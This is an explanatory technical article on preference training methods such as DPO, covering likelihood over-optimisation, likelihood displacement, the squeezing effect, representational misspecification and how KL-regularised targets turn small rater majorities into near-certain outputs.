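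There is also a theoretical case for the NLL term. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) starts from the fact that a finite set of comparisons is compatible with many rewards. The method therefore trains the policy against a pessimistic reward, one that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy little advantage over a baseline policy. The formulas for the best policy show how this leads to an NLL term:

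1. For any reward r, the best policy earns β log Z after the KL penalty.
2. Under the same reward, a baseline answer y earns β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.
3. Subtracting the second from the first cancels Z. The policy's advantage is −β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), averaged over the baseline's answers.
4. The pessimistic reward minimises this advantage plus the loss on the comparisons, which is the DPO loss once the policy stands in for the reward. Since π₀ is fixed, the advantage is an NLL loss up to a constant.

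If the baseline's answers are the preferred answers in the data, the result is DPO with the extra term. The derivation assumes that choosing the reward before the policy gives the same solution as choosing the policy first. It justifies caution about uncertain rewards, but it doesn't show that copying the preferred answers helps a model that already writes better ones.

### Testing whether higher likelihood is better

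Shi and colleagues tested whether developers need to keep the likelihood of preferred answers high. They used the term likelihood over-optimisation for raising that likelihood past the point where the model's own answers improve. They started from the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's instruction-tuned Command R and trained them with the hinge loss, DPO and IPO, using six settings of each method's main coefficient. For the hinge loss, that coefficient was the weight of a term that encourages the policy to keep preferred answers more probable than they are under the reference model, so the hinge runs varied how strongly training supported the likelihood.

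Shi and colleagues used two datasets. UltraFeedback had 62,600 pairs for training and 647 for evaluation. The other, a private set of more than 100,000 pairs, covered code, safety, tool use and conversations in several languages. Each training run lasted at most one epoch. The researchers tracked the likelihood of the preferred answers in the evaluation pairs, which the models had not trained on.

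The models answered 433 other prompts, including coding tasks, reasoning questions and requests for answers of a certain length. A private reward model, which ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard, compared their answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models. The main measure of quality was win probability.

### The best results came at middling likelihoods

Win probability rose with the likelihood of preferred answers up to a point and then fell. Compared with a straight line, a quadratic curve reduced the typical error by 24% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger. A quadratic never fits worse than a line, because it has an extra coefficient, but here it removed more than 40% of the squared error. The plot includes several checkpoints from each run, so the points are not independent and the curve is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent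 points. The pattern was similar against all five competitors, but this adds little independent support because the same reward model judged every comparison.

A wider likelihood gap between preferred and rejected answers did not guarantee better results either. In the DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback, very wide gaps coincided with falling win probability after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the epoch. This resembles the decline at large KL divergences, but Shi and colleagues plotted quality against the likelihood of particular texts rather than the policy's distance from the reference model.

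Calculations on a toy problem confirm that a policy with a lower loss can also have a lower win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) compares two policies that choose among three answers, one with probabilities of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33 and the other with 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The first has the lower DPO loss (0.59 versus 0.64), but it wins slightly less often against the starting model (0.69 versus 0.70) and has moved further from it. The difference in win rate is small but involves no sampling error, so noisy evaluation cannot be the only reason that a lower loss can fail to produce a better model.

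Shi and colleagues also checked whether answer length could explain their curve. If models with lower likelihoods wrote longer answers, a judge that favours length might have preferred those answers. The correlation between likelihood and length was −0.11 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.20 for the larger one, and neither was statistically significant. This makes a simple length effect unlikely, but correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If answers were longest at middling likelihoods, where win probability peaked, the correlation could still be close to zero.

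They then trained models with DPO at three values of β with four weights for the NLL term. The win probability barely changed when the term had little effect on the likelihood. When the term did raise the likelihood, higher likelihood could still come with worse answers. Developers can therefore use the term to adjust likelihood, but they still have to find the right level.

On factual recall, by contrast, models with higher likelihoods scored better. This was true on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, two sets of general-knowledge questions. The score measured how many words an answer shared with the reference answer, which favours short replies. For a question about where Dakar is, "Senegal" scored 100%, while a correct two-sentence reply scored 8.7%. Shi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge whether the smaller model's NaturalQuestions answers were correct. Scores were higher overall but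 the trend remained, so brevity did not fully explain it.

They interpret the trend as better memorisation of facts. The runs with high likelihoods may instead have changed the model less, so it kept more of its original knowledge. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Signs that likelihood has fallen too far

Moderate falls in likelihood were associated with better answers, so developers need a way to tell when a fall is excessive. Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both based on the ten most probable next tokens. Neither requires a judge, so developers can monitor them during training.

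One is a fall in the entropy over those ten tokens. Entropy can rise and then fall while the likelihood of the preferred answer keeps falling. Suppose that at some point in an answer, only two next tokens are plausible. The token from the preferred answer has probability 0.8 and the alternative has 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. When training lowers the preferred token's probability to 0.5, entropy rises to 1 bit, because the two tokens are now equally likely. If training lowers it further to 0.1, the alternative reaches 0.9 and entropy drops to 0.47 bits.

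In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often began to fall when win probability peaked. Shi and colleagues infer that the model had begun to favour tokens that people would not choose. The policy was becoming more concentrated at each step while the preferred answers were still becoming less likely, so low likelihood and high concentration can occur together.

The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten tokens. If that total drops from 98% to 80%, the total for all other tokens rises from 2% to 20%. The output becomes more random, and the model may switch languages mid-answer. This happened in hinge runs whose entropy never began to fall, so monitoring entropy alone would not have revealed the problem.

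Both signs appear when training has made preferred answers too unlikely, which is the opposite of the likelihood over-optimisation in the paper's title.

The evidence is broader for the entropy sign than for the other sign. Entropy began to fall in poorly performing runs with both datasets and both model sizes. The total probability of the ten tokens fell only in the 7-billion-parameter hinge runs on UltraFeedback, and did not fall in the paper's three additional sets of training curves. Shi and colleagues identified both signs from the same kind of curves that they then used as evidence for them. They suggest stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold, but they did not choose a threshold in advance and test it on new runs.

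### Does greater diversity explain the improvement?

Shi and colleagues explain the curve by proposing that a slightly lower likelihood makes outputs more varied, and that this variety helps the model generalise to new prompts. The first part of this explanation has some support, since for each of the three losses, the runs with lower likelihoods generally had more distinct n-grams across their answers to different prompts. This was not guaranteed, because a less likely preferred answer can go with either more or less varied outputs, as in the cat names example.

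The evidence for the second step, that greater diversity raises win probability, is weaker. The two rose together early in training, but many other things also changed, including how well the model followed instructions. None of the runs changed diversity while holding the likelihood and the rest of the policy's behaviour fixed. Later in training, cross-input diversity kept rising while win probability fell. Shi and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant or nonsensical tokens, which raise diversity scores based on n-gram counts.

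In this study, "generalisation" also has the narrow meaning of win probability on the 433 open-ended prompts, as estimated by a reward model. The experiment did not compare performance on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task, so it does not show whether a model's skills transfer.

However, quality and diversity can improve together. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, replaced the DPO loss with a broader family of losses, and some of these gave both a higher win rate and higher entropy than DPO. Because these losses changed both at once, the result can't show that greater diversity caused the higher win rate.

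### The quality of the preferred answers

A simpler explanation for the curve is that some preferred answers are not worth copying. A comparison shows only that one answer is better than another. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose answers typically deserve 9 out of 10. If the preferred answers in the data deserve 8 and the rejected ones 6, the ranking is right, but making the preferred answers more likely can make the model worse.

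D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets that Shi and colleagues used. Command R may also have written better answers than many of these. If so, making the preferred answers less likely could have improved Command R even if diversity had no effect.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the idea with two losses. One raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected answers, while the other lowers both but lowers the rejected answers' probability further. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs made from the same 32,000 prompts and measured the change in its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the change in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints, on the June 2024 version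 of the benchmark.

| Source of the preferred answers | Quality relative to the model's own | Raising their likelihood | Lowering their likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, from UltraFeedback | Mostly worse | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| The model itself, the better of two samples | Slightly better | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, revising the model's answer | Better | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, writing a new answer | Better | −1.70 | −6.50 |

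In every row, the quality of the preferred answers correctly predicts which loss does better. The difference for the UltraFeedback answers was less robust, since the two losses were nearly tied on the August version of the benchmark, at +4.65 and +4.80. The last row also shows that good preferred answers are not enough. GPT-4 Turbo's new answers differed from the model's own in many ways unrelated to quality, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think that training exploited those differences. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the same answers raised the score by 2.45 points.

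Other experiments show that a model can learn from comparisons between two answers that are both worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, filtered UltraFeedback to keep only answers from models weaker than the one they were training. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO, which also used the rejected answers, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

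In a controlled test, Geng and colleagues started with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO, with the three-heading answers preferred to two-heading ones, raised it to 81.1. DPO had trained the model to add headings, and it went far beyond the number in the examples, until nearly every word was a heading. This kind of extrapolation lets DPO improve on weak data, but it can also take a preference to an absurd extreme.

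Only copying preferred answers also limits how much a model can improve. Suppose both answers in each pair come from the starting model and raters always pick the better one. A policy that copies the preferred answers perfectly is then equivalent to drawing two answers from the starting model and keeping the better one. If there are no ties, it beats a single new answer from the starting model two times out of three. Keeping the best of 16 answers would win 16 times out of 17. To win more than two times out of three, the policy has to depart from the distribution of preferred answers in the data.

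### Chat and mathematics favour different choices

The case for keeping preferred answers likely is strongest in mathematics, where the preferred answer is often a correct solution. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a variant of DPO that scores answers by their average log-likelihood per token, without a reference model, and compared it with many other methods. The table shows some of the results for an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat benchmark on which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the scores shown are corrected for answer length.

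| Training method | Supervised term on preferred answers | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO | No | 40.3 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | No | 44.7 | 50.7 |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | 26.9 | 66.6 |
| CPO | Yes | 28.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | Yes | 28.5 | 64.6 |

The methods with a supervised term kept nearly all of the model's mathematical ability but gained little in chat. DPO and SimPO gained much more in chat but lost almost 20 points on GSM8K. These methods differ in other ways, but adding a supervised term to SimPO itself also raised the GSM8K score and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score. The contrast was similar but smaller for a Llama 3 model that started from the base version. For an instruction-tuned Mistral model, the methods differed little in mathematics.

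Later studies disagree about whether chat performance improves when preferred answers become more likely or less likely. In *AIPO* (2024), which trained models over repeated rounds of new comparisons, performance improved even as the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers both fell. The researchers still added an NLL term because they were concerned that rapid changes in the output distribution would destabilise training. *SimPER* (2025) reports the opposite association. Its method lowered the likelihood of preferred answers less than SimPO did, and beat the best competing method on AlpacaEval 2 by about 5 points. *DPO-Shift* (2025) describes a way to raise the likelihood of preferred answers, though this narrows the gap between preferred and rejected answers. A small shift of this kind gave better results than DPO for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

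These findings are compatible with a peak at a moderate likelihood, since a method can approach the peak from either side. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) adopt this view in *AlphaPO*, citing Shi and colleagues for the claim that a controlled fall in likelihood is useful and an excessive one harmful. Their method adds a parameter to SimPO that controls how far the likelihood falls, and it improved AlpacaEval 2 results by a relative 7% to 10% for two models. But a theory that allows improvement in both directions is hard to refute unless it predicts where the peak lies. Shi and colleagues found the peak only after training, and nobody can repeat their experiment exactly because the smaller model, the prompts and the judge are private.

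Developers still use likelihood terms. *GroupDPO* (2026), a method that learns from several answers per prompt, needed an NLL term on the good answers for performance and stability. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that adding the term to DPO improved results. *SLIME* (2026) combines a term that raises the likelihood of the preferred answer with a penalty that stops tokens in the rejected answer from becoming extremely improbable, because a rejected answer may still contain sound grammar and reasoning.

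The best values for other training settings also depend on the evaluation. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and β. For the 4-billion-parameter model, chat benchmarks favoured a learning rate of 0.0000004, while benchmarks with fixed answers favoured one five times as high. A higher learning rate usually moves a model further from its starting point, so this result does not fit a simple rule that factual tasks need less change than chat.

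A bad choice of settings could undo the benefit of preference training. The best and worst settings for that model differed by 295 Elo points in chat, and the worst left it below its starting level. Validation loss was a poor guide to which settings were better. On a scale from 0 (best setting) to 1 (worst), the settings with the lowest loss averaged 0.62 for chat and 0.50 for the fixed-answer benchmarks.

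## Where does the probability go when preference training lowers the likelihood of both answers?

When DPO lowers the likelihood of both answers, the probability they lose goes to other answers, which may be better or worse than the preferred one. The DPO loss still falls if the gap between the two widens, for example when the preferred answer's log-likelihood drops by 5 and the rejected answer's by 20. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the fall in the preferred answer's likelihood "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example if they mean the opposite.

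### What the loss leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible answers. In the data, the first answer beats the second in one comparison and loses to it in another. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy also gives them equal probability. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both do this, but the second puts all the probability on an answer that appears in neither comparison. The second policy is a limiting case, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) has exactly the same loss as (0.5, 0.5, 0).

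The loss leaves the same freedom when the data contain no contradictions. Suppose the first of three answers is always preferred to the second. Policies that give the three answers probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.10, 0.01, 0.89) then have equal losses, because both make the preferred answer ten times as likely as the rejected one. A real dataset contains only a few of the vast number of possible answers to each prompt, so the loss puts no direct constraint on the rest.

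Because the gap is measured in log-probabilities, cutting the rejected answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 widens it as much as raising the preferred answer's from 0.09 to 0.90. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer therefore dominates the loss, which can approach zero whether the preferred answer's probability rises or falls.

Pipano and colleagues found that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. The ordinary KL penalty sums π₀(y) · t log t over all answers, where t is the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). Because t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, the restricted penalty is lowest when the answers in the dataset fall to about 37% of their original probability. If some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as theirs, every optimal policy for this objective reduces them to that level or below.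 Pipano and colleagues propose replacing t log t with a function that is lowest at t = 1.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested where training leads, using a small decision tree instead of language. A policy makes three decisions with three options each, so there are 27 possible paths. They trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of the paths, then trained it on a single comparison between two of those three. With DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, substantial probability moved to paths outside the comparison, mostly to a few of them, and the probability of the compared paths often fell. Repeated DPO runs differed widely, and in some the preferred path kept much of its probability. This variation is expected from a loss with many equally good solutions, but it does not explain why training moves towards one solution rather than another.

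### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer an explanation based on how models compute probabilities. For each possible next token, a model computes a score called a logit. It exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to 1. A training step that pushes one token down changes the logits in two ways:

- Every token's logit rises by that token's own probability, times the step size.
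- The logit of the token under pressure also falls by the full step size.

Likely tokens therefore get a larger boost than unlikely ones. For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step of size 1 pushes the last one down. The logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99, which multiplies the probabilities by 2.01, 1.22, 1.09 and 0.37 before rescaling. The table shows the result, along with two other steps of the same size.

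| Step | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.20 |
| Push D down | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.90 |
| Push A down | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| Push C up and D down | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.003 | 1.38 |

Lowering D's probability by less than 0.01 raises A's by 0.10. Nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C, which training did not target directly. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability, and they find that the effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the rejected token is unlikely. Lowering the probability of A, the most likely token, instead spreads that probability to the other tokens.

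The last row of the table shows when DPO avoids the problem. DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. The upward push adds 1 to the preferred token's logit and subtracts each token's probability from its own logit. The downward push subtracts 1 from the rejected token's logit and adds the same probabilities back. The probabilities cancel, leaving +1 for the preferred token and −1 for the rejected one. So in a single choice where each token's logit can be adjusted independently, the preferred token always gains probability.

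The cancellation fails for longer answers because, once two answers differ, the model predicts each later token from a different preceding text. The downward push on the rejected answer's later tokens therefore has no upward push to offset it. If the model had separate logits for every possible preceding text, the preferred answer would still become more likely. But the predictions share the network's parameters, so the squeezing can spread to the preferred answer's tokens. This sharing means displacement can occur even when each answer is a single token.

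Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons. They tracked the likelihood of the answers in 500 of these comparisons, as well as rephrasings, answers to other questions and random sentences. Nearly everything they tracked became less likely during DPO. The likelihood of the preferred answer fell more slowly than that of its rephrasings, so the upward push on it did have some effect.

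The missing probability went to the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over an eight-epoch run, faster than the log-likelihood of the preferred answers rose during supervised fine-tuning. The model became much more certain about each next token, but the tokens it favoured were not necessarily good ones, because squeezing strengthens whatever the model already favoured. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links this effect to answers that keep repeating the same phrases.

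The theory suggests a counterintuitive remedy, which is to run supervised fine-tuning on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO no longer pushes down answers that are already improbable. Ren and Sutherland tried this on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Before DPO, the model trained on both kinds of answer was slightly worse than the standard one, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The most likely tokens also gained less probability than in the standard run, as the theory predicts.

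DPO's weighting of pairs gives limited protection against squeezing. The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so it starts at 0.5 for every pair, even if the model would almost never write the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces squeezing to such "easy negatives" and found that the weight often fails to reduce their influence enough.

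### When the two answers are too similar

Razin and colleagues found displacement in a much simpler setting, with one prompt and two single-token answers. They explain it in terms of the model's internal geometry. A network turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and it stores another list, an unembedding, for each token in the vocabulary. To compute a token's logit, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. All tokens share one hidden embedding, so training cannot change it for one token without affecting the others.

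Suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No" and (−2, 1) for "Never", and that raters prefer "No" to "Never". To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the difference between their unembeddings, which is (1, 0). If training changes nothing else, a step of size 1 changes the logits by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15, the model ends with 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen, but both have become less likely, and the probability they lost has gone to "Yes". This happens because the two negative answers have the same second component, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves the unembedding of "Yes".

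These numbers are invented, but Razin and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. They trained on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agrees with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
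| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in likelihood, in the third row, was harmless because the probability went to other ways of writing "Yes", such as with a lower-case letter or a leading space. The size of a fall is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does.

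For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

where the dot is the same multiply-and-sum operation. A high score means that the rejected answer's embeddings point the same way as the preferred answer's, so that pushing one down pulls the other down with it. The score also tends to be higher when the rejected answer is the longer of the two, because the products of hidden embeddings are nearly always positive.

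They tested the score by training on sets of 512 pairs chosen at five levels of similarity. The likelihood of the preferred answers fell further as the score increased, but it rose on the lowest-scoring pairs. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the drop in likelihood. Earlier work had attributed the drop to pairs with similar wording, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers who agree that similarity is the cause have measured it differently.

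#### Training to refuse that produced compliance

Razin and colleagues' most worrying result comes from safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model marked refusals as preferred over compliant answers, and a reward model broke ties.

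Training lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the training prompts, both answers were refusals, so the models were being trained to prefer one refusal over a similar one. As with "No" and "Never", probability moved to the opposite response, in this case complying with the request. The training had no helpfulness objective that could explain the change.

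Razin and colleagues prevented the drop and raised refusal rates by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Filtering still worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

However, the filter does more than remove similar pairs. The low-scoring pairs it keeps more often contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, which makes the intended distinction clearer and may explain part of the gain. Either way, developers have reason to avoid using pairs of near-identical refusals to teach a model to refuse.

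### When the model cannot represent the reward

Similar pairs and unlikely rejected answers cause problems during training, but *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that even perfect training on unlimited data can lower the probability of the best answer. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. A real model has a limited number of parameters, so it cannot set each answer's probability independently, and some rewards have no matching policy. DPO then fits the closest reward the policy can represent, and which one is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

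The example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A, and with β = 2 the DPO loss is lowest near θ = 0.5. The probabilities become 0.51 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.31 for C, so B, the best answer, loses almost half its probability and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B instead, θ ends near −0.25 and the average reward rises to 2.09. RLHF with an accurate reward model would favour B in both cases, because it uses the reward of every answer the policy produces.

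In ordinary displacement, both answers in a pair lose probability, but the preferred one gains relative to the rejected one. Here A gains probability while B loses it, so the policy ends up favouring A even though B is better. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each training answer to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.3% with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. It scored 25.4% before training. The theory covers policies that stay close to the reference model, and the experiment does not show how much of DPO's lower score came from this limitation in what the policy can represent. Gopalan says in the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that there is no general way to predict from the data whether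 the outcome will be good or bad.

### Why a falling likelihood can be a good sign

Rafailov and colleagues argue that developers should expect the likelihood of preferred answers to fall. In the standard pipeline, supervised fine-tuning has already taught the reference model to imitate those answers, so they resemble samples from it. The average change in their log-likelihood is then approximately

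Σ π₀(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = −KL(π₀‖π)

This quantity starts at zero, and any change to the policy, good or bad, makes it negative. In the cat example with β = 0.5, even the best policy makes answers drawn from the reference model less likely by 0.18 on average.

In summarisation experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates first rose as the likelihood of preferred answers fell, then declined as it fell further. They conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement. Shi and colleagues found a similar peak in win rates at middling likelihoods.

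The argument shows that a fall in the likelihood of both answers doesn't prove that training has failed, but it doesn't show where the probability goes. Where it goes matters most when few answers are acceptable. A request for a poem has many good answers that could gain probability, whereas nearly every alternative to a correct proof is wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* gives this as the reason for the drops in mathematics and reasoning performance that several groups have seen with DPO. Refusals are similar, because the alternative to refusing an unsafe request is often to comply with it.

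The total log-likelihood can also exaggerate the change. If five tokens in a 200-token answer drop from a probability of 0.5 to 0.001, the answer's log-likelihood falls by 31, even if the other 195 don't change. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a few such outlier tokens account for a significant part of displacement, and that a penalty aimed at them reduced displacement.

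### Offline and on-policy training

DPO usually runs offline, on a fixed set of answers often written by people or other models. Many of the rejected answers are then improbable under the policy, and these cause the most squeezing. On-policy training draws answers from the current policy, so the rejected ones tend to be likely, and lowering their probability spreads probability out, as in the row of the first table where A falls. Unlike offline training, it can also correct a bad answer outside the data that gains probability, because the policy will eventually produce that answer and the reward model or rater can mark it down.

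Training on the model's own answers is not enough to get these benefits. The refusal experiment used answers collected from the model once, before training, and included no checks of what the model wrote as it changed.

Displacement can also occur in methods that sample new answers during training. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often gained very little probability during this training, or lost some, which it calls lazy likelihood displacement.

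The problem can be worse for models that use tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that models trained with GRPO to use a search tool became steadily less confident in their answers until training collapsed. It identifies two conditions under which a correct action loses probability: the incorrect answers are unlikely, and their embeddings resemble those of the correct ones. The first is the condition for strong squeezing, and the CHES score measures the second, so squeezing and embedding similarity may be parts of the same process.

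### Concentrated or scattered

The lost probability can concentrate on a few tokens or scatter across many, depending on the model's next-token distribution at each step and on which tokens training pushes down. It concentrates when one token is already much more likely than the others and the rejected token is unlikely. This is the usual situation in offline DPO, because a fine-tuned model gives most next tokens almost no probability. The token that gains probability may be a good one, or it may begin a stock phrase or a harmful answer.

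When training lowers the probability of the most likely token and no other token is a clear second, the lost probability spreads across many tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.70 and 300 others share the remaining 0.30 equally. If one training step lowers the first token to 0.63, the lost 0.07 is spread across all 300 others, most of which may make no sense in context. Repeated steps like this could produce the increasingly random output that Shi and colleagues saw in some hinge runs.

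The preferred answer's likelihood falls whether training has moved probability to rephrasings of it or suppressed good answers generally, so developers need other measurements to tell the two apart. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) tracks the likelihood of both the preferred answer and rephrasings of it. If the rephrasings gain the probability the original loses, the model has kept the meaning and changed the wording. If all of them become less likely while the gap to the rejected answer widens, training has suppressed good and bad answers alike. Entropy at each step then shows whether the probability has gone to a few tokens or to many unlikely ones, and reading samples shows whether the outputs that are now most likely are any good.

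## Would perfect optimisation still give narrow outputs?

Perfect optimisation would often still give narrow outputs, because the distribution that training aims for is often narrow itself. Displacement and squeezing are failures to reach that target. If the reward model predicted raters' choices exactly and training found the exact maximum of reward minus the KL penalty, neither would occur, and the result would be the policy derived earlier, π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Korbak and colleagues argue for separating the choice of target from how well training approximates it, since either can go wrong without the other.

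Comparing two answers shows how lopsided the target is. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the result as

log(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = log(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

One answer can become much more probable than another because it has a higher reward or because the reference model already favoured it. A small β magnifies the effect of a difference in reward.

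### Small preferences become near-certainties

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers, the first of which 51% of raters prefer. Without a KL penalty, the best policy never gives the answer that the other 49% prefer. With a penalty of weight β, it gives both. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two rewards differ by log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. If the reference model assigns both answers equal probability, the best policy gives the first one 51% of the time with β = 1, 60% with β = 0.1 and 98% with β = 0.01.

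The general rule comes from Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. When a share p of raters prefers answer y to the only alternative, the best policy satisfies

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p^(1/β)

A reward model trained on enough comparisons reproduces the raters' shares, so exp(r(y)) is proportional to p. The best policy uses exp(r(y)/β), which is therefore proportional to p^(1/β).

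According to Slocum and colleagues, published work usually sets β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent 1/β lies between 10 and 100. With β = 0.1, a preference of 80% to 20% becomes odds of 4¹⁰ to 1, and the policy gives the minority's choice about once in a million answers. The rule extends to several answers if p is the share of people who like an answer best. In their example, a survey question about the best way to reduce income inequality, opinion splits 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gives the four options equal probability, the best policy with β = 0.1 picks the leading option 99.996% of the time.

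These figures assume that the rewards keep their Bradley–Terry scale, since only the ratio r/β matters. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β can correct a reward model whose confidence is wrong. But a reward model that has overfitted its comparisons usually exaggerates the gaps between answers. Shrinking those gaps takes a β above 1, and the usual values are below 1, so they widen the gaps further.

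Whether the amplification is a fault depends on what the answer is for. If a developer wants to please one user and knows nothing about that user's taste, the majority answer is the best bet. With an 80–20 split, it pleases 80% of users, whereas a policy that copies the split pleases only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Disagreement can also be noise. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of conversations, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. When disagreement comes from random error, favouring the majority helps cancel out individual mistakes.

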